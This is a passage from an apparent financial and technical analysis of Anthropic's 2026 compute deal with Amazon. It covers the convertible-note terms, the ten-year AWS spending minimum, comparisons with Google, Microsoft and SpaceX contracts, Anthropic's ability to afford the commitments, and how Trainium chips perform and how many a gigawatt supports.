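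The cap costs Amazon very little in the meantime. Because the notes convert into a fixed number of shares, Amazon gains from a higher share price whether or not it has converted them. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Amazon with the seven suppliers, who had promised to buy a fixed $26 billion of shares at the IPO price. At the final price of $83, the suppliers received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74, the middle of the expected range, while the shares behind Amazon's notes were worth $16.6 billion more.

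### What Amazon would receive for the next $5 billion

Before the IPO, Amazon's money bought nonvoting preferred stock, as in the Series H purchase. After the IPO, Amazon receives shares when Anthropic draws funds, within the limit set by the ownership cap. Amazon's existing shares are now Class N common stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public. According to the S-1 cover, Class N stock has no vote except where the law requires one, and it generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

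If the cap prevents part of a draw from becoming shares, that part remains an interest-free note. Anthropic's agreement with Google for the November stock sale had a similar provision. If the full purchase had taken Google over its own ownership limit, Google would have received fewer shares and a "rollover note" for the rest of its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

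Amazon still holds notes that the cap prevents it from converting, so it probably has little or no room for new shares. If room opens up, Amazon would also gain more by converting its old notes, at $2.09 or $5.05 a share, than by buying shares near today's price. That may be why it was not among the seven suppliers that bought stock alongside the IPO. Unless Amazon waives the cap, most of the next $5 billion would therefore probably reach Anthropic as an interest-free loan.

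Amazon's $5 billion loan to Anthropic carries no interest. By comparison, Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% a year, compounded quarterly, on the notes that cover its chip rent. At that rate, interest on $5 billion would come to about $465 million in the first year. If Amazon's new notes convert into shares, as the old ones do, Amazon would gain from any rise in the shares' value, and the true cost to Anthropic would depend on the conversion price. Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in the exhibits.

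If Amazon paid the IPO price, the entire $15 billion would buy about 181 million shares, or 1% of the company at a $1.5 trillion valuation. That is less than Amazon bought with the first $5 billion in April. A price fixed at an earlier valuation would give Amazon much more.

### How Amazon could recover the older loans

If the older notes reach maturity without converting, Anthropic has to repay the principal. It can pay in cash, but Zinner reports that Amazon can choose "set-off" instead, which means subtracting what Anthropic owes on the notes from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

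Amazon regularly owes Anthropic money. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, the cloud company collects the payment, deducts its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Amazon also buys Anthropic's models for its own use. The filing refers only to "certain" agreements, so it is unclear which of these payments the clause covers.

If $1 billion of notes came due while Amazon owed Anthropic $1.5 billion for sales of Claude, Amazon could settle both debts by paying Anthropic $500 million. Anthropic would still owe its full bill for AWS capacity, because set-off in this case reduces only Amazon's payments to Anthropic.

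Amazon has no reason to use this right while Anthropic's shares trade anywhere near $83, because conversion would give it shares worth at least sixteen times the principal. If the cap prevented conversion, Amazon could waive it. The share price would have to fall by about 94% before repayment became the better choice for the notes that convert at $5.05, and by about 97% for those that convert at $2.09.

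In a collapse of that size, Anthropic might well be unable to pay all its creditors. Amazon would then be better off than most of them, since it could keep money it already held while others waited to be paid. The clause is best understood as protection against an unlikely disaster, and it protects only the principal, which is small compared with what Amazon would already have lost on its shares.

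### Google's facility

Google made a similar agreement with Anthropic a month before Amazon did, but with different conditions. The main terms in the October S-1, as Zinner describes them, were these:

| Term | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date of agreement | April 2026 | March 2026 |
| First purchase of preferred stock | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Further financing still available | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion |
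| Main condition | Compute-capacity milestones under agreements with Amazon | Revenue targets for the previous twelve months, and conditions under certain third-party compute agreements |
| Ownership cap, which the investor can waive | 12% | 14.99% |

Anthropic can request Google's money through December 2030, but Google can postpone any funding that depends on revenue targets. Anthropic had drawn none of the money by June 30, although it said it had historically exceeded those targets. The targets are blacked out in the public exhibits, as are the capacity units in the Amazon agreement.

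The amount available from Google has probably halved since then. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock alongside the IPO, and any purchase would reduce its remaining commitment by up to the same amount. In November it used the option to buy about $10 billion of stock at the market price of $83 a share, which should leave about $10 billion of the facility. Anthropic received this money without needing to draw on the facility.

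Something similar may have happened in May. Rijo described $30 billion of Google funding that could depend on revenue targets, while Zinner put the figure at $20 billion. The Decoder reported that Series H included $15 billion that cloud providers had already announced, including $5 billion from Amazon. If Google supplied the other $10 billion and deducted it from the $30 billion, the two accounts agree. Google's commitment would then have shrunk without a draw, which would make it more likely that Amazon's Series H purchase didn't depend on a milestone either.

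Google and Amazon have protected themselves against different risks. Google uses revenue targets to limit the chance of putting more money into a business that has stopped growing, but this makes the money harder for Anthropic to get just when weak sales would make it most useful. Amazon ties its money to the growth of Anthropic's use of AWS through capacity milestones. Anthropic could in principle draw that money during a bad year for sales if its AWS capacity kept increasing, but it would also have to pay for the additional capacity.

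## What Anthropic must pay AWS over ten years

Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. If its usage costs less than that, it owes Amazon the difference. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

### The terms of the minimum

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that Anthropic's promise to pay lets other companies finance its data centers. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic was committed to about $321.4 billion of future leases but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment over the half-year.

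The best public guide to what counts toward the AWS minimum is the April announcement, in which Anthropic named the Graviton and Trainium chips but described the commitment as one to "AWS technologies". That phrase could include storage, networking and perhaps the Nvidia chips that AWS rents out, but neither company has confirmed that any of these count. Burke (2026), in *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*, interpreted the commitment more narrowly, as spending on Amazon's own chips.

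Some of the money will probably pay for chips that Anthropic was already renting, because the commitment covers Trainium2 and Anthropic was running Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips when it signed. If its rent for those chips since May counts toward the $110 billion, the deal brings Amazon less than that amount in new business.

Sean and Zinner both report one total for the whole period and no yearly minimum payments, though a contract of this size could well contain a payment schedule that Anthropic has kept confidential. The price of each chip or unit of power is not public either. Zinner adds that the payment for any shortfall is subject to adjustments and exceptions, but doesn't specify them.

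The spending probably starts low and rises. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the filing's table of commitments shows payments of $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028 for longer-term contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and others. Spread evenly, the minimums at the three cloud companies alone would come to about $34 billion a year, more than the table shows for all these suppliers in 2027. Payments to at least one of the three must therefore start below its annual average. Amazon could easily be one, because it will deliver the capacity in stages.

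Disappointing demand does not release Anthropic from the contract, and on the terms reported so far, neither does a better chip from another company. A breach is "material" if it is serious enough to undermine the purpose of the contract, and "uncured" if the party at fault has not fixed it in the time allowed. A few weeks' delay in delivering chips would probably not be an uncured material breach, but a long failure to deliver might be.

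### Two worked examples

Over ten years, $110 billion averages $11 billion a year, or about $917 million a month. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $39.5 billion. The average AWS payment is about 28% of that annual rate and more than twice Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

If the minimum applies only to the ten-year total, Anthropic would owe nothing extra in a year when it spent less, but it would have to spend more in later years. For example, if it had spent $50 billion by April 2033, it would need to spend an average of about $16.7 billion a year over the last three years to reach the $100 billion minimum.

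If Anthropic spent only $90 billion by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion, before any adjustments, and would receive no computing power for that money. In effect, it would have paid $1.22 for every dollar's worth of capacity it used. If late deliveries by Amazon caused part of the shortfall, the adjustments would presumably reduce the bill, but the published terms do not confirm this.

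Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that distributes work among Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic could therefore move work to AWS if its spending there fell behind. This would help only to a limited extent, because Anthropic must also meet a minimum at Google, and work moved from Google to AWS would no longer count toward it.

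The minimums at the three cloud companies are also large compared with what Anthropic now spends on long-term capacity. About $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute expense went on short-term commitments. The other $4.9 billion, for long-term capacity, works out to about $19.5 billion a year. That spending has to grow by about three quarters to reach the $34 billion average of the three minimums. Anthropic is not necessarily behind already, because Microsoft's minimum did not begin until November and the others may start low.

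### The price per gigawatt

Dividing $110 billion by 5 gigawatts gives $22 billion per gigawatt over ten years, or $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year, which would be very cheap.

The closest comparison is the reported price of Anthropic's Google capacity. The Information reported in May that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years, in a deal that included 5 gigawatts of capacity. That comes to $8 billion per gigawatt per year, more than three and a half times the Amazon figure. This is what a customer pays, including the supplier's profit, so it differs from an estimate of what a gigawatt costs to build and run over its life. The calculation also assumes that all 5 gigawatts are available from the first day. If Google delivers them gradually, the price per gigawatt in use is higher.

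The table shows how much capacity $110 billion would buy for a full ten years at different prices. The $4 billion price is only an illustration, included in case Trainium is much cheaper than Google's chips.

| Price per gigawatt per year | Capacity that $110 billion buys for ten years |
|---|---|
| $2.2 billion (the minimum divided by 5 gigawatts) | 5 gigawatts |
| $4 billion (illustration) | 2.75 gigawatts |
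| $8 billion (reported Google plan) | About 1.4 gigawatts |
| $50 billion (Colossus 1, from Augment's figures) | About 0.2 gigawatts |

The Colossus 1 price is an outlier. It may be too high because the monthly payment Augment reports for the site may also cover capacity elsewhere.

Anthropic expects to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Amazon's capacity by the end of 2026. At Google's reported price of $8 billion a year per gigawatt, keeping 1 gigawatt until April 2036 would cost about $75 billion, which is most of the $100 billion minimum. The remaining $25 billion would pay for less than half a gigawatt more over the same period.

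Chips also wear out or become obsolete in well under ten years. According to Forlini, the chip leases for Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for dedicated data centers, last five years. Keeping a gigawatt of capacity competitive until 2036 would probably require at least two sets of chips, and $22 billion would have to cover both sets, the buildings and the electricity.

Anthropic and Amazon therefore probably never intended the $100 billion minimum to cover all 5 gigawatts. It may be enough for part of that capacity, but Anthropic's bill could be several times the minimum if it takes all of it.

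Anthropic's Google contract has a similar gap between the minimum and planned spending. The minimum is $121.3 billion, or about $24 billion per gigawatt if it covers the same 5 gigawatts, which is close to the Amazon figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $200 billion, and in a shorter time. Zinner warns that it is unclear from the filing whether the minimum and the $200 billion cover the same agreements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

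Three days after the announcement, Burke asked whether the AWS deal was a bargain. Nobody outside the two companies can tell from the figures of $110 billion and 5 gigawatts, because the answer depends on the price of each Trainium chip and its performance.

### How Anthropic's other contracts compare

Anthropic has accepted almost the same terms from Google as from Amazon. Its Microsoft deal protects it somewhat better, and its SpaceX deal gives it much more freedom. The exit terms and the amounts and dates in the table come from Sean and Zinner.

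| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon fails to remedy a serious breach |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google fails to remedy a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or in part, for capacity not delivered |
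| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice after January or March 2027, depending on the agreement |

The minimum Anthropic must spend with Google is only about 10% larger than its minimum with Amazon, but Anthropic has less time to spend it. Anthropic's first filing put the Google minimum at $114.5 billion, and the amended filing a week later raised it by $6.8 billion, as Rijo noted. Anthropic has separately agreed to buy more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, from Google and other providers, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this purchase out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on delivery, deployment and price.

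The Microsoft contract divides capacity into blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered, which protects it against late delivery. Sean notes that Microsoft had told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late. The reported Amazon terms contain no such right, although the unexplained adjustments might have a similar effect.

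The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, because Anthropic can cancel with three months' notice. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. If it canceled then, it would pay about $9.3 billion over the notice period and owe nothing more for the canceled capacity after that. If it gave notice as early as possible, it could end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

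But SpaceX can give notice too, and it might do so when chips are scarce and Anthropic needs them most. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. The arrangement has grown since then, so the cost would probably be higher now.

Anthropic also seems to pay a high price for compute contracts that it can leave. Its expensive short-term compute cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and it has not named the supplier. SpaceX reported $5,028 million of revenue in the same quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors points out the match but does not conclude that the two sums are the same. They probably at least overlap heavily. If so, Anthropic is paying SpaceX a premium for capacity that it could get quickly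 and can give up, while Amazon is providing cheaper capacity more slowly in return for a ten-year commitment.

### Whether Anthropic can afford it

Zinner reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about double its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, they were 55% of revenue, or $8.9 billion out of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Kahn reports that revenue rose 1,300%, or fourteenfold, between the two periods. That implies revenue of about $1.2 billion and compute costs of about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so compute costs grew roughly fourfold.

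The quarterly results are less reassuring. The first-quarter amounts below are the half-year totals less the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | Profit of $1.0 billion |
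| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's compute costs rose by 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Between the second and third, they rose by 80 cents. The expensive short-term capacity explains much of the change. (The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half arose almost entirely outside the company's operations.)

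Anthropic can easily afford the AWS minimum taken alone. The average annual payment of $11 billion is 16% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments, enough to pay the entire ten-year minimum at once. The November share offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but some of that may have gone to existing stockholders, because Anthropic's S-1 also provided for them to sell shares in the offering.

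However, the same cash must also cover Anthropic's other commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total in the November 10 amendment at $900.9 billion, of which the AWS minimum is about 12%. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated two possible revenue totals for roughly the same twelve months. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, Anthropic will take in $193.6 billion, and the $70.7 billion in commitments will equal 37% of that. If growth slows sharply, revenue will be $81.7 billion and the commitments will equal 87% of it. The lower total corresponds to the growth rate falling by about two thirds every quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, until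 revenue is almost flat.

Anthropic could survive the slower year. Its operating expenses other than compute were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, or $5.7 billion without the $2.0 billion of non-cash donation charges. That is roughly $23 billion a year. Adding the $70.7 billion brings costs to about $94 billion against revenue of $81.7 billion, and Anthropic could cover the $12 billion gap many times over from its cash. This estimate is rough because payments due under contracts are not the same as expenses in the accounts.

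The commitments would be much harder to cover after the first year. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of them to arise before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion over three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. On the slower path, annual revenue would level off at around $84 billion. To keep compute spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate.

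Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, a site or regulatory approval. For example, according to Cape Fear Advisors, a $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda does not secure a lease on its facility. AWS is a more dependable supplier than a company that still needs a lease, so Anthropic is more likely to have to pay it.

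### The case for fixed costs

A fixed cost helps a growing company because it shrinks as a share of revenue. Anthropic could not have sustained an $11 billion payment to AWS on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. At the third quarter's annualized revenue, the payment takes 16 cents of each dollar, and it would take 8 cents if revenue doubled again.

Anthropic's recent results support this argument. According to Zinner, the company said in its prospectus that its results improved between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Buying ahead also protects Anthropic from prices like those it paid for short-term compute in the third quarter. Investors can also predict a fixed bill more easily than one that changes with the market, which PitchBook cites as an advantage of contracted costs.

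The benefit lasts only until Anthropic is using all the capacity it contracted for. Its compute bill rose 77% in the third quarter, faster than revenue, because it needed more than it had contracted in advance. A ten-year contract with AWS holds down the cost of the capacity it covers, but Anthropic will still have to buy more if it grows beyond that.

Because the minimum is set in dollars, Anthropic would also get more computing for the same money if AWS lowered its prices as chips improved. But it would have to use more computing to reach the minimum, which would be harder if demand were not growing too.

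### The danger if growth slows

As Kahn warned, many of Anthropic's customers can leave, but Anthropic would still owe its compute bills. If revenue fell by a fifth from its third-quarter level and the compute bill stayed the same, compute costs would rise from 58 to 73 cents per dollar of revenue. Slower growth alone could cause similar trouble, because Anthropic's commitments increase over the next few years.

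Anthropic acknowledges the risk in its filing, writing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time. Some of its current revenue may also be insecure, because Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers that violated its usage policy.

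One remedy is to get long-term commitments from customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving businesses to multi-year contracts they cannot cancel, in which they commit to minimum spending in return for lower prices. These contracts make revenue more predictable but reduce what Anthropic earns from each token.

In a slowdown, Anthropic could also do less research, use more of its existing capacity for customers and delay buying more. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, so most of the $8.9 billion compute bill was for other things, including developing new models. Anthropic would still have to pay AWS the minimum, and it could lose more customers later if it spent less on new models.

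Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. This means it tries to be able to pay its bills in all but the worst tenth of cases. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic estimates those odds, and Anthropic made the AWS commitment four months after he described the rule.

If Anthropic had to cut back, it would probably start with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors makes the same assumption, because the SpaceX capacity is expensive and Anthropic can give it up on 90 days' notice. Ending both agreements would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate, more than three times the average AWS payment. Anthropic would still owe Amazon its minimum until April 2036.

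## Trainium chips and the five gigawatts of capacity

Anthropic will spend most of the money on using Amazon's Trainium chips. Five gigawatts would power roughly 4.8 million chips of the 2024 generation or 3.4 million of the 2025 generation. Anthropic was using a little over one million chips when it signed the deal. By late 2026, there was public evidence for only a small part of the new capacity.

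### How a Trainium chip works

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. A large model does hundreds of these steps for every token.

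A Trainium2 or Trainium3 chip has eight cores, each built around a 128-by-128 grid of small arithmetic units. The core loads a block of weights into the grid, then passes the input numbers across it. Each unit multiplies the incoming number by its own weight, adds the result to a running total from its neighbor, and passes the new total to the next unit. Finished sums come out at the edge of the grid, so the chip does not have to store every intermediate result in memory.

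The grid can work only as fast as the chip supplies it with weights, which are stored in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude, but Amazon's own model Ergo can serve as an example. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for any one token. Stored at four bits each, those 55 billion weights take up 27.5 gigabytes. A Trainium3 chip reads 4.9 terabytes a second, so it would need 5.6 milliseconds to read them. This limits it to about 180 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users together is more efficient because the chip can apply weights it has already read to several requests.

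Ergo's weights take up 550 gigabytes and a Trainium3 chip holds 144, so at least four chips have to share the model and exchange results for every token. Amazon connects up to 144 chips into a machine called an UltraServer, using fast direct links called NeuronLink. A slower network joins UltraServers into clusters within and between buildings, as Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes.

AWS has also started to offer Trainium3SR, a variant that avoids the memory bottleneck. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reported its launch on December 1. The chip relies on memory inside the processor, which is much faster than stacked memory but holds far less. Ergo produces 2,200 tokens a second on it, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). The April announcements did not name this chip.

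### How it differs from an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia originally designed its graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, and has added special hardware for AI in each generation since 2017. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) points out that Amazon designed Trainium for machine learning from the start. A GPU runs thousands of small threads and switches between them while some wait for data. Trainium moves whole blocks of a matrix at a time, largely on a schedule that software sets in advance. In the paper's tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory speed even when it moved small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do.

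This design leaves more work to the software, which has been Trainium's main weakness. AI researchers have written code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for well over a decade. Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium was good at inference but less suited to research, where people keep changing the model's design and need many different operations. AWS has since made the chip work directly with PyTorch, the standard toolkit for AI research. Chen and Patel liked the new version but found a couple of bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity.

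This affects Anthropic less than it would most customers, because Anthropic's engineers write low-level code for the chip themselves. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to run "rollouts", in which a model attempts tasks many times so that training can reinforce the better attempts. Rollouts are part of training, but the computation is much like inference, which is what the chip does best. Amazon says that Anthropic also trains Claude on Trainium, and rollouts may make up a good part of that training.

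A single GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system has about twice the speed and twice the memory of a Trainium3 chip. But Amazon joins 144 Trainium3 chips in one machine, while Nvidia joins 72 GPUs, so the two machines have similar total speed and memory on paper. Amazon competes on price. It pays for Trainium's design and manufacture but not for Nvidia's profit margin, which Xie and colleagues describe as a huge markup.

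### The three generations in the deal

The figures for Trainium2 and Trainium3 below are AWS's published specifications. For Trainium4, AWS gives only multiples of Trainium3. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, updated those multiples on December 1, 2026, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
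|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 1.3 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | At least 7.5 petaflops (3 times, a target from 2025) |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | Not supported | 2.5 petaflops | About 25 petaflops (10 times) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 96 gigabytes | 144 gigabytes | About 288 gigabytes (2 times) |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 terabytes a second | 4.9 terabytes a second | About 24.5 terabytes a second (5 times) |
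| Power efficiency | | 40% better than earlier generations | Twice Trainium3's |
| Most chips in one machine | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |
| Availability | December 2024 | December 2025 | From the second half of 2027 |

NAND Research's *Research Note* cites AWS's claim that a Trainium3 UltraServer has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer. Part of that gain comes from having 2.25 times as many chips, and each chip is a little under twice as fast.

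Trainium4's tenfold gain applies only to 4-bit numbers, which save memory and time but are less precise. Developers use them more for inference than for training. The gain looks larger because Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. For work that needs 8-bit precision, the threefold target from 2025 is a better guide. Tasks that depend mostly on reading weights from memory should speed up about fivefold, in line with the increase in memory bandwidth.

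Customers cannot yet use the chip, and AWS has raised two of its targets for it since 2025, when it promised six times the 4-bit speed and four times the bandwidth. 智东西 reports that AI agents helped with the design by running hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel. In less than a week, they did circuit work that used to take months, and they made one key circuit 30% more efficient.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced that AWS would use its NVLink Fusion technology to connect Trainium4 chips. The figures AWS gave a year later were for its own NeuronLink, so it is unclear how many Trainium4 machines will depend on Nvidia's links.

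### What the Graviton cores do

Anthropic's commitment also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. A core is the part of a processor that runs a program, and the newest Graviton chip, Graviton5, has 192. If Anthropic used only Graviton5, 20 million to 90 million cores would be about 100,000 to 470,000 chips, far fewer than the Trainium chips.

AI agents need these processors because much of their work is ordinary computing. When Claude fixes a bug, Trainium generates the new code, but a CPU has to open the files, compile the program and run the tests. Each agent does this in its own isolated environment. Anthropic needs many such environments for customers, and probably many more for training, in which the model practices on huge numbers of programming tasks. If each environment used two cores, 30 million cores could run 15 million at once. Graviton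 chips also prepare data for the Trainium chips, which would otherwise sit idle.

### Project Rainier

Anthropic's largest group of Trainium chips is Project Rainier, which Amazon announced in December 2024. It spans several data centers, the main one on 1,200 acres of former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana. Construction there began in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), and seven of the 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. Each building covers more than 200,000 square feet, and the finished site will draw 2.2 gigawatts.

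Amazon declared the project fully operational in October 2025, when those seven buildings held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the number should pass one million by the end of the year. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, though neither company said how many were in Indiana.

Outside estimates suggest that most of them were. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, and measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It put New Carlisle at about 690,000 H100 equivalents on March 23, 2026. A Trainium2 chip has about two thirds of an H100's 8-bit speed, so 690,000 H100 equivalents is about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips.

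By October, the New Carlisle site had reached 818,000 equivalents, or about 1.25 million Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The computing equipment alone used 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site as the world's largest AI data center by current power. Another Epoch AI page ranks it second, behind SpaceX's Colossus 2, for which Epoch AI has published two different figures.

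Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates that the site has cost $39.3 billion so far, compared with the $11 billion Amazon announced for it in 2024. The 2024 figure probably didn't include most of the chips.

### How Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers

Annapurna Labs, which designs Trainium, was an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought in 2015 for a reported $350 million. According to *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* (Erlichman, 2026), much of the design work now takes place in Austin, Texas, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips.

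Amazon says engineers from Annapurna and Anthropic talk almost every day, about everything from small software improvements to the basic design of future chips. Anthropic can tell Annapurna where its training runs lose time. If the arithmetic units often sit idle for lack of data, for example, a later chip could have more bandwidth instead of more arithmetic units. Anthropic's advice in 2026 can influence the software immediately, but a chip takes years to design and manufacture, so the advice probably came too late for most of Trainium4.

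The extent of Anthropic's influence on any particular chip is not public. The companies have good reason to stress the collaboration, since it makes Trainium look more attractive to other buyers. Still, the claim that Anthropic has influenced the chips is plausible, because few other customers have run Trainium at close to this scale.

Amazon says the resulting improvements benefit other AWS customers, so Anthropic is helping to improve chips that its competitors can rent. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips outside AWS in 2027, which would let those competitors buy them too. In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna into a separate organization, led by Peter DeSantis, that reports to Amazon's chief executive rather than to the head of AWS.

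### How many chips a gigawatt supports

AWS does not publish the power use of its chips, but one way to estimate it for Trainium2 is to divide the 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at New Carlisle by the 1.25 million chips there. This gives about 830 watts per chip, including its share of processors and networking. Epoch AI finds that a data center's total power, which includes cooling and electrical losses, is typically about 1.3 times what its computing equipment uses. That brings the estimate to 1.08 kilowatts per chip, or about 925,000 chips per gigawatt.

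The second estimate uses the plans for the site. If seven buildings hold 500,000 chips, 30 similar buildings would hold 2.14 million. Dividing the planned 2.2 gigawatts among them gives 1.03 kilowatts per chip, or about 970,000 chips per gigawatt. The two results are close, and the table uses a figure between them. New Carlisle has less cooling equipment than most sites, so the true power per chip could be somewhat higher.

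The table's Trainium3 figures are based on the assumption that "40% better" efficiency means 40% more 8-bit computing per watt. Each chip is 1.94 times as fast as a Trainium2 chip, so on that assumption it would use about 1.4 times as much power.

| | Total power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | Chips in 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | About 1.05 kilowatts | 950,000 | 4.8 million |
| Trainium3 | About 1.5 kilowatts | 690,000 | 3.4 million |
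| Trainium4 | 2.2 to 7.3 kilowatts | 140,000 to 460,000 | 0.7 million to 2.3 million |

The range for Trainium4 is wide because it is unclear how AWS measured the doubled efficiency. If AWS used 4-bit numbers, a chip ten times as fast would need five times the power of a Trainium3, which seems too much for one chip. With 8-bit numbers and a threefold gain in speed, the chip would need only 1.5 times the power, so the lower figure is more likely. Either way, a gigawatt of Trainium4 should do about twice as much computing as a gigawatt of Trainium3. If Anthropic can wait, it therefore gains from having more of its 5 gigawatts arrive late in the contract.

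### What "up to 5 gigawatts" promises

The only dated capacity commitment in the announcements is "nearly" 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. They also don't specify how much of the capacity will use each generation of chip, which could easily change the amount of computing by a factor of two.

The companies also do not say whether the five gigawatts refers to the data centers' total power or only the power that reaches the computing equipment. If it is the total, about 3.8 gigawatts would reach the equipment. If it is the equipment alone, the sites would need about 6.5 gigawatts in all.

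This year's "nearly 1 gigawatt" is almost certainly in addition to the chips Anthropic already had, which supports its description of the 5 gigawatts as new. Its existing one million Trainium2 chips use an estimated 1 gigawatt. If this year's figure included them, Anthropic would have gained almost nothing in 2026 from a deal that it said would "quickly expand" its capacity.

Amazon is unlikely to build all 5 gigawatts on the basis of Anthropic's minimum payment alone. At New Carlisle's cost, the buildings and chips would come to between $146 billion and $190 billion, depending on how the companies count a gigawatt. That is well above the $110 billion Anthropic must spend, and Amazon would also have to pay for electricity and replace worn-out chips. It would presumably build the later stages only once Anthropic ordered them or other customers wanted them.

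### Whether the capacity is arriving

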